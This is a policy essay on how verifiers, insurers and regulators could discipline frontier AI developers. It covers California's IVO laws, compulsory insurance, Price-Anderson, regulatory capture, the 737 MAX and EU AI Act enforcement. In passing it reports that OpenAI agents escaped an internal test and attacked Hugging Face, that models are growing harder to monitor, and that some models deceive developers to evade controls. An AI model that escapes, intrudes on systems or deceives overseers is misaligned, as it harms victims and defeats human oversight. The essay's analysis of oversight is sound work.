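Hadfield would discipline verifiers through their licenses. A verifier that loses its license loses all its clients at once, so the government can discipline a whole industry by watching a handful of firms. This should work for harms that show up often, such as leaks of customer data. But to catch careless verifiers before a rare catastrophe, the regulator would have to repeat some of the tests itself, so it would need much of the expertise that licensing was supposed to let it do without.

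Governments have long relied on private verifiers to certify ships. A shipowner chooses and pays a classification society, which inspects the ship and issues safety certificates on behalf of the country where the ship is registered. Some owners moved to a more lenient society when a strict one demanded repairs, a practice known as class hopping. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, which the Italian society RINA had certified, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tons of oil. French courts later held RINA partly responsible.

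European port authorities now publish how often they detain ships for faults that a classification society should have caught, and the leading societies exchange a ship's records when its owner switches societies. Both remedies could apply to AI. A developer that failed verification by one independent verification organization (IVO) could be required to tell the next one about the failure, and the state could publish how often its own spot checks contradicted each IVO's findings.

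A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a license if few verifiers are left. US prosecutors faced a similar choice in 2005, when the accounting firm KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. They deferred prosecution in return for $456 million, and many observers thought they feared losing another large auditor so soon after Arthur Andersen collapsed. If only three or four IVOs could test a frontier model, closing one could delay every developer that used it, including the careful ones. Fines and temporary suspensions would be easier to use.

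### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California considered a fairly generous version of this bargain before settling on a modest one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the bill's drafts. An early one would have had the state Attorney General approve private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim produced evidence to rebut this. Victims who sue for negligence already have to prove it, but a certificate would have given juries an official reason to believe the developer.

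The legislature dropped the presumption and later a planned state commission on AI safety. In late August 2026, BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of the commission and of provisions for state safety standards, but still considered a California framework for IVOs premature.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on September 9, along with a companion law, AB 1405. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses, among other grounds. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. It could still be lenient in the hope of repeat business.

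The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favor. An audit could also help the victim, because if it found a weak classifier, it would show that the company knew about the problem before releasing the model.

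The public may learn little from these audits. IVOs must report every year on their methods and funding, but SB 813 doesn't make them publish what they found at a particular company. They also may not test models very hard. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a Fathom author in the Washington Examiner, likens independent verification to a crash test of the product itself, as distinct from an audit of whether a company kept its word. SB 813 calls for IVOs that can assess a model's risks, but it defines their audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An IVO could meet that definition by examining procedures without ever attacking a classifier.

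AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts such audits in California must first register with the agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not conduct an audit if a financial or business tie would be expected to impair its judgment. Mondaq adds that auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign someone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company.

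An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a company until 12 months after they had audited it. The final law is weaker and bars them only from seeking or negotiating a job there during the audit.

Nine days after Newsom signed the laws, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 1, 2028, to May 1, 2027, and the deadline for the auditor registry from January 1, 2029, to December 1, 2027. It also called for advice on tougher rules, including one that would place IVOs inside the laboratories of large frontier developers. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts Newsom chose to give that advice.

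The resulting recommendations came out in mid-November and look much more like a regulatory market than SB 813 does. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings.

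The advisers also took the leniency problem seriously. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they want the state to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting the companies hire them. At a state Senate hearing in October, METR staff member Rif Saurous had said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that they can continue their work. METR takes no payment from these companies, so auditors evidently can face this pressure even without a fee.

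None of this binds anyone until the legislature passes it. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he doesn't mention IVOs in the promise as CalMatters quotes it.

### Connecticut, Illinois and Congress

Connecticut enacted a voluntary pilot in the spring of 2026. LawAI reports that the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs over several years, and that their certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely. A pilot is a sensible way to learn whether verifiers go easy on their clients, provided the state re-tests some of the systems they certify. Without re-testing, the state will mostly learn whether companies value the certificates.

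In July, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Starting in 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). A state that requires audits doesn't have to offer developers protection in court as an incentive. But yearly audits would lag behind model releases.

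The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain licensed independent verification organizations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. House members introduced the bill in July, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The November elections only somewhat improved the prospects for a successor. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic seats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, and he thinks an AI bill could get them. But President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

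| Scheme | Does it require audits? | Who chooses the auditor? | What an audit or certificate buys in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer | Evidence that is relevant but not conclusive |
| California's November 2026 proposal | Yes | The developer, or possibly the state | No new protection announced |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | The developer | Some help, short of full protection |
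| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Presumably the developer | None known |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, for the largest developers | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | None known |

In nearly every row of the table, the company being examined chooses its examiner. LawAI proposes replacing this arrangement with compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that was lenient with a developer would have to help pay for any resulting accident.

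### A company that cannot pay for a catastrophe

Insurance matters most when a company could do more damage than it could pay for. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has $100 billion in assets, and each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that one of its models causes $1 trillion in harm. A safeguard that costs $500 million a year would eliminate the risk.

The expected harm to society is 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, which is twice the safeguard's $500 million cost. But the company can lose no more than its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year, and it saves a net $400 million a year by going without the safeguard. A larger legal penalty wouldn't help, since the company would already be bankrupt.

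Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. Its managers may sincerely believe that they are weighing costs against risks, but they leave out the $900 billion that others would lose.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed dealing with this by charging companies more for smaller accidents. Suppose the same weakness also causes a near miss in 1 percent of years, and courts award $50 billion each time because it could have been a catastrophe. That adds $500 million a year to the company's expected losses, enough to make the safeguard worthwhile. But courts would have to award huge damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen, and the US Supreme Court has discouraged punitive damages of more than about nine times the actual harm.

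### What compulsory insurance changes

Insurance makes the insurer's money available for claims, in addition to the developer's. If a law required the developer to carry insurance, the insurer would charge a premium that reflected the risk, so the developer would pay for that risk every year instead of only after a disaster. In the table, the insurer is assumed to pay claims first, with the developer paying the rest until its assets run out. The premium is assumed to equal the claims the insurer expects to pay, and to fall to zero if the developer adopts the safeguard.

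| Cover required | Yearly premium without the safeguard | Company's own expected loss | Total cost of going without | Does the company buy the $500 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $100 million | $150 million | No |
| $400 billion | $400 million | $100 million | $500 million | It makes no difference |
| $900 billion | $900 million | $100 million | $1 billion | Yes |

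So the law would have to require more than $400 billion of cover before the safeguard paid for itself. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025, and that money already covers losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. No group of insurers is likely to stake most of it on one AI developer. An insurer's losses are also capped, as the developer's are. If its policy limit is $50 billion, it loses $50 billion whether the accident costs $50 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

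Insurance could help a lot with accidents that fall within a policy's limit. A $50 billion policy would cover an accident far larger than the Hugging Face breach, and the insurer would care about every safeguard that made a claim less likely. Smaller accidents are also more common, so insurers can learn from them. A rule that prevents a $1 billion failure may sometimes prevent a larger one with the same cause.

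The premium also has to depend on the safeguard. An insurer that couldn't tell whether the company had one would charge the same price either way. With $900 billion of cover, the company would pay $900 million regardless, and the safeguard would save it only the $100 million risk to its own assets. If the policy covered the full $1 trillion, the safeguard would save it nothing, so the company would have less financial reason to adopt it than if it had no insurance. An insurer therefore needs much the same access as a good auditor, or has to hire one. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects some of the demand for audits to come from insurers. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, helps fund the institute he founded to promote audits.

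Insurance also can't make up for weak liability law. An insurer pays only what its client owes, so if victims could prove their case only half the time, every premium in the table would fall by half, as would the company's own expected loss. Even $900 billion of cover would then barely justify the safeguard. For insurance to work, a legislature would probably have to make developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes, meaning they would pay no matter how careful they had been.

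The insurance group AIG is a prominent counterexample to LawAI's central claim that insurers judge risk honestly because their own capital is at stake. Before 2008, AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and held far too little money to pay if many failed together. The US government committed about $180 billion to rescue it. AIG's own capital was at stake, but for years its staff earned bonuses on premiums from a risk that hadn't materialized yet. If a disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, an insurer that charged too little to cover it would collect premiums for a thousand years, on average, before having to pay for the disaster.

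An insurer is a better judge of safeguards than a verifier that loses nothing if it is wrong. But a government regulator would have to check that the insurer holds enough capital and prices the risk seriously.

### Insurers' retreat from AI risk

Companies might find few sellers if a law required them to buy AI insurance today. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from company policies. Verisk, which drafts standard forms that many insurers use, had already prepared exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble getting insurance. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another person familiar with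 the policy said the amount was much lower.

Insurers have two good reasons to be cautious about covering AI. They price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but have almost no comparable record for AI. They also rely on accidents being mostly independent, so that premiums from all their clients can pay for the few who make claims in a given year, but one faulty AI model could fail at thousands of companies in the same week.

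CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* suggests starting with a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's, to supply the missing data. It describes the database as the cheapest of its proposals and the one the rest depend on. It also recommends licensing IVOs and preparing a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. The database should help with frequent harms but would help less with catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and companies may hesitate to report incidents that could raise their premiums.

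Exclusions have some value as a warning, because they show a business that specialists in risk don't want to share this one. They also leave the business as the only source of compensation for its victims. A developer that can't buy cover at any reasonable price will argue that compulsory insurance amounts to a ban. A ban might be the correct result if the insurers are right about the danger, but if they have refused only because they lack data, the law would keep useful models off the market for no good reason.

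### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The US nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover a reactor up to only $60 million, and companies wouldn't build plants that could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get the industry started and has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065.

The scheme now pays for an accident in layers:

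- The plant's operator must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If that runs out, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the remaining cost, up to about $158 million for each reactor.
- Liability then stops, at roughly $16 billion for one accident, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

This arrangement helps victims of a serious accident because money is available to compensate them and operators give up some of their usual legal defenses. Every operator would also pay for an accident at another operator's plant, so each has a reason to care how its competitors run theirs. The system has worked for accidents of modest cost. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

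The US scheme has never had to cover a disaster like Fukushima. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of that disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, which is nearly 12 times what the scheme would pay.

The cap also makes the incentive problem worse. If the invented developer had the same protection, it, its insurer and all its competitors together could owe at most $16 billion, and 0.1 percent of that is $16 million a year. The developer would therefore reject a safeguard costing $20 million. Without the cap, it would pay up to $100 million for one, because its whole $100 billion would be at risk.

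Nuclear plants are safer than this arithmetic suggests because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them, inspects them and can shut them down. Congress never expected insurance to do that job. A legislature that copied Price-Anderson for AI but left out the regulator would protect developers from ruin and give them less reason to prevent accidents.

The size of the pool would be another difficulty. The United States has more than 90 large commercial reactors, but only six companies signed the White House Accord. At $158 million each, the six would raise less than $1 billion. They could afford far more. A charge of $10 billion each would raise $60 billion and give every developer a strong interest in its rivals' safeguards. But to see those safeguards, the developers would have to share information that they now keep from each other.

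### Verifiers and insurers on release day

Under current California law, an IVO wouldn't affect Friday's launch. The state hasn't designated any yet, and the company wouldn't have to hire one. Even a certified company could launch after a failed test. It might lose its certificate and weaken its position in a later lawsuit, but it would still have the $150 million from launching on time.

Suppose instead that the law forbade a release without an IVO's approval. On Monday the IVO would see the failed test and refuse. The chief executive might then call a second, more lenient IVO. A rule making the first refusal binding until the company had repaired the classifier would prevent this, as would having the state assign the IVO. Approval of a good model could still take too long, so an IVO would need a deadline for its decisions and staff who could repeat a test within days.

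With compulsory insurance, the company would have to tell its insurer about the failed test. An insurer can often refuse to pay a client that hid an important fact, so a chief executive who kept quiet could be risking the whole company. Laws on compulsory car insurance often make the insurer pay the victim anyway and then recover the money from the driver. An AI law should probably do the same, or the public would lose its protection whenever a company hid such a fact.

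The insurer could then price the risk of Friday's launch. Suppose the developer has $100 billion in assets and $50 billion of cover, and the weak classifier adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe before the engineers repair it. The expected harm is $100 million. If waiting would cost the company $80 million, net of sales that are only delayed, it ought to wait. But the insurer would charge only $5 million extra, because its losses stop at $50 billion. The company's own assets would bear another $10 million in expected losses. Since that $15 million total is less than the cost of waiting, the company would pay the extra premium and launch.

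In practice, no insurer could tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 one. An insurer would be more likely to refuse to cover the model until the classifier passed. If the law forbade selling a model without cover, that refusal would stop the launch more reliably than any premium would.

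## Government regulators

A verifier or an insurer can stop a launch only if a legislature has made their approval compulsory. A legislature could also let public officials set the standard, demand the test results and order a company to hold a model back. The European Commission has had such powers since August 2026. In June, the US federal government kept two new models from general release, under a testing program that was officially voluntary. British officials test models before release but can't block them.

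### The case for public responsibility

Governments can bind competitors at the same time. In the two-developer game, a law that punishes cutting safeguards changes both developers' decisions. This explains why a chief executive like Amodei might ask for regulators who can block his own releases, since they could block his rivals' too.

No single government can regulate every competing developer. The EU can regulate companies that sell in Europe, and California can regulate those that do business there, but a Chinese developer that sells only at home can ignore both. The case for giving regulators responsibility is therefore strongest when the leading developers all need the same market.

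Governments can also compel developers to hand over evidence. An outside evaluator sees only what its contract allows, while a regulator with legal powers can demand a document and fine a company that withholds it or gives a misleading answer. But officials have to know what to ask for, and they may not learn of an incident until the press reports it.

Officials also answer to voters, including people who never bought an AI product but could die in an epidemic that AI helped to start. Voters can't control individual product launches through elections, but they can change a government's general direction. In one November 2026 exit poll, 56 percent of US voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centers, which many people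 dislike because of their effect on electricity bills, so the result is weak evidence of how many voters want stricter safeguards.

These arguments are about what a government could do. Critics reply that, in practice, regulators often lack the expertise to judge a frontier model, act too slowly, come to serve the companies they oversee, or use their powers for political ends.

### Which checks officials should do themselves

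The objection about expertise matters less if regulators can leave some of the auditing to others. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compare nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They find that public bodies tend to do more of the work when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, checking is difficult and the auditor must see sensitive information. At nuclear plants, officials collect and judge much of the cybersecurity evidence themselves. Private parties do most of the testing of radio devices, which are numerous and mostly harmless.

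They derive a three-step procedure from these cases. A government first decides whether a check is critical enough to need an auditor that the company didn't choose. It then considers who has the staff and access to do the work, or could acquire them most efficiently. Finally, it picks the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

For frontier AI, this would make officials or experts they appoint responsible for tests that need inside access and concern dangers such as biological weapons. Private auditors could examine a company's governance, most of its security and its results on standard benchmarks, and the government would check the auditors. In the release-day case, a public tester would repeat the attacks on the classifier, and a private auditor could find out why no director had heard about the result.

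The study by Stein and colleagues describes how governments divide the work but does not measure whether the division prevents accidents. Aviation is one of the industries with the most public involvement in their study, yet it also had one of the worst recent failures of delegation.

By one estimate, a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU would need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people working on a single threat. At the US Food and Drug Administration, more than 70 percent of auditing team members are technical specialists. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on AI models, is far from this level of staffing. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's unit for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to employ at least 160 people on general-purpose models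 by 2030.

Higher budgets would solve part of the problem, but governments can't easily match private salaries. Nearly 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Some experts still choose to work for a government. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

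### How regulators become captured

Hiring from industry brings in expertise, but it may also bring in the industry's view of what is reasonable. This can contribute to capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the companies it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few companies may each gain millions from a favorable rule, while the public's losses are spread across so many people that few fight it. The companies therefore lobby harder, and regulation may protect them from competitors.

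An established AI developer could support an expensive licensing system because a start-up couldn't afford the paperwork. Regulators may also come to favor the industry without any lobbying, if they rely on companies for technical information or hope to work for them later.

Hatheway has this worry about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes its tests can end its cooperation, though that doesn't show that the tests are lenient.

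### How Boeing's employees came to certify the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it has long authorized some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees once reported directly to FAA engineers, but under a system introduced in the 2000s, manufacturers chose and managed them. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

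Boeing had a commercial reason to hurry. Its rival, Airbus, had begun selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing plane in late 2010, and Boeing responded by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Boeing also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed extra simulator training, which gave it a reason to present the changes as minor.

One change was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but important FAA staff did not learn the full extent of the change. Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 certification plans initially to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

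Some Boeing employees were authorized to act for the FAA and owed their duty to it, but Boeing decided their pay and careers. In an internal survey, 39 percent of those who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A House committee later found several cases in which these employees knew about a safety concern but the FAA did not hear of it.

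On October 5, 2018, a new law encouraged the FAA to delegate still more. The first 737 MAX crash came 24 days later. FAA staff then estimated that the planes could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault, but the agency let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, in March 2019, when China, the EU and many others already had. Delegation was therefore only part of the failure, because the FAA was also slow to use its power to stop the planes despite a serious warning.

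Congress changed the system in December 2020 but left delegation in place. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and those employees may talk to the agency directly. Managers who interfere with them can face penalties. Manufacturers have to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA can't delegate certification of certain critical design features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about how pilots will react.

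An expert panel required by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder but not impossible, because managers could still affect the employees' salaries and layoff rankings. A developer's safety staff would face the same conflict of interest if an AI regulator let them certify their employer's models.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A regulator also needs a rule for deciding what it oversees. Most early proposals for regulating frontier AI covered any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should instead cover large companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development.

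A fixed limit on training compute goes out of date partly because computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $3 million in ten years, and the limit will catch many small developers. Legislators tried to prevent this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million to SB 1047. But training compute is also becoming a worse guide to danger, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

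A company can also create risks that aren't tied to any one model. An employee might sabotage an internal system, or a thief might steal a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore want regulators to look at a developer's activities as a whole. They leave open how strict the duties should be and accept that some duties could still concern particular models.

They also reject regulating mainly by use, which would put separate duties on the hospital, bank or school that applies a model. Such rules can slow adoption and would put much of the work on customers who can't see or change the model's training.

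The main weakness of a company-based rule is that a small firm could build something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by modifying another developer's published model. A limit low enough to catch every such firm would also cover hundreds of harmless ones. The approach works best while only a few companies can afford frontier development. It also offers some protection against the capture Stigler described, because start-ups would be exempt from rules that established developers might otherwise use against them.

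The summer's incidents strengthen the case for regulating AI companies rather than just their products. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. A law that covers companies could plainly apply to such a test, but a law that covers products on the market might not.

### The European Commission's first enforcement

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that sells general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever it is based. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

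The European Commission can now take three increasingly severe steps with providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the provider to make changes. Those changes can include restricting the model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

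The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue last year is $600 million. In the release-day case, a fine that size cancels out the $150 million gain only if the company has at least a 25 percent chance of being caught. A young company's revenue may also have doubled since the year used to calculate the fine.

On a page about its new powers, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its preferred first tool. It can draw on experts to prepare for those talks, including a scientific panel of 60 members, whom it describes as independent in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

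The Commission moved beyond dialogue in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, convened the panel on October 9, and the AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about security, outside testing and monitoring. It sent further questions on November 6. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that these covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, the concern the dismissed OpenAI researchers had raised.

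Virkkunen told reporters that both companies had reported incidents as required, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also thought the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing, and a legal duty to report incidents is of limited use when a company hasn't noticed them.

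KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that on November 24 the Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its October requests for information. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not ordered a company to change anything or imposed a fine, although some outlets had already called the October requests an investigation.

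Any case may depend on whether the Act covers models in testing, which a court may have to decide. Some lawyers say it applies only once a model is on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this reading, the Commission could punish an escape but would have little authority over the test beforehand. Bloomberg's sources suggested more broadly that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek notes that the Act requires providers of the riskiest models to address risks from development as well as use.

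The objection about slowness is partly right here. Four months after it gained its powers, the Commission was still reading answers about events in July. Four months is slightly longer than the gap between a developer's major releases, which is about 110 days. A full case could take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, €120 million, two years later. A developer could release six or seven major models in that time.

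A regulator can influence a company before issuing a final ruling. Christoph reports that platforms took an earlier EU law more seriously once the European Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office can also make a company's promise to fix a problem legally binding, which could be much quicker than a fine. An open letter that Uuk summarizes urges the EU to use all its powers and build the capacity to check developers' claims, because many of the strictest duties still depend on what the companies declare.

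### California and New York

State laws are narrower. If a large developer breaks California's SB 53, for instance by ignoring its own safety framework, the Attorney General can seek at most $1 million per violation. In the release-day case, a company certain to pay that penalty would still gain $149 million by launching on Friday. The law works mainly by producing information that directors, journalists and others can use.

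Even the information regulators receive has gaps. The "critical safety incidents" that developers must report are mostly events that kill or injure people. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under a different category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute nearly every part of that definition.

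The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, because large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks those models pose. In this respect it is closer to the company-based approach, although its duties still depend partly on how much computation was used to train a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The final law requires faster incident reports than California's, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Like California's law,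 it requires companies to describe their safeguards but does not let officials block releases.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an order can't repeal a state law. Congress could override these laws, though National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* considers this much less likely since the November elections.

### Washington's voluntary testing program

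The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could act quickly without a new law. Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a classified, officially voluntary program for testing frontier models. Soon afterward, the administration revoked public access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's latest model, over security fears, leaving it unavailable for weeks. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of US companies, reportedly at the government's request.

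In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the policy analyst Dean Ball calls this a licensing system in all but name. Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, thinks its concerns about catastrophic risk are legitimate. But he objects that nobody, including the officials deciding, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Because the officials had no standard for approving a model, he expected them to keep saying no.

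He also points out that delaying a release hurts the developer, which earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Delay also postpones the broad use that helps a company discover which guardrails are too weak or too strict. Ball says he is not giving OpenAI's views, and his argument would suit any developer that wants to release models sooner. But his complaint about missing standards is convincing even for someone who wants stricter rules, because a company can't fix a safeguard to meet an unwritten requirement.

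CAISI would have been the obvious body to write one. It had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. But Ball writes that senior officials fired its new director, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period and couldn't talk to other agencies. The government therefore restricted frontier models while sidelining many of the people best able to test them.

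This kind of discretion also makes political misuse easier. There is no public proof that officials held back Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 to punish or reward anyone. But without a published standard, a developer can't show that it met the same requirements as a rival that received a different decision, and a court has little to review. Companies may then try to please the president instead of improving their safeguards.

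Governments can also press a developer to loosen its restrictions. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Officials may reasonably want to decide how the military uses software it buys, but within months the same government was deciding whether Anthropic could release its next model, which gave the company good reason to worry about refusing the government's demands.

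The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has clearer legal authority over companies that deceive their customers, and these could include developers that make false claims about their safeguards. Reuters reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can compel documents in such an inquiry, but it has no system for approving models before release. Its independence is in doubt because Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, even though the statute allowed removal only for cause.

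Requiring regulators to publish their criteria, give written reasons for their decisions and face quick appeals to a judge would reduce the risk of political misuse. These requirements would slow officials down somewhat, but developers would know what to fix.

### What the new Congress may do

Democrats, who will control both chambers from January 2027, can start with powers that don't need the president's signature. National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents early that year. Leading House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can decline a request, but committee majorities will be able to issue subpoenas. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin suggests making employees testify under oath about whether their companies withheld embarrassing safety results.

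Several Democrats also want new laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the committee that handles much of technology policy, proposes enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable for harm an AI system causes through conduct that would be illegal for a person. The bill would fit the Hugging Face breach, because a person who broke into the company's computers would have committed a crime. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, wants an independent agency to oversee developers.

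Trump opposes binding rules, and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. National Law Review therefore doubts that many of the proposals will become law before the 2028 elections. Narrower measures have a better chance if members of Congress attach them to spending or defense bills, which a president is reluctant to veto. Wiblin would use such a bill to fund CAISI properly, but more staff would help only if the administration let them work.

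### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards, often before release. It has no legal right to see a model and can't delay a launch. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the government has not introduced a bill.

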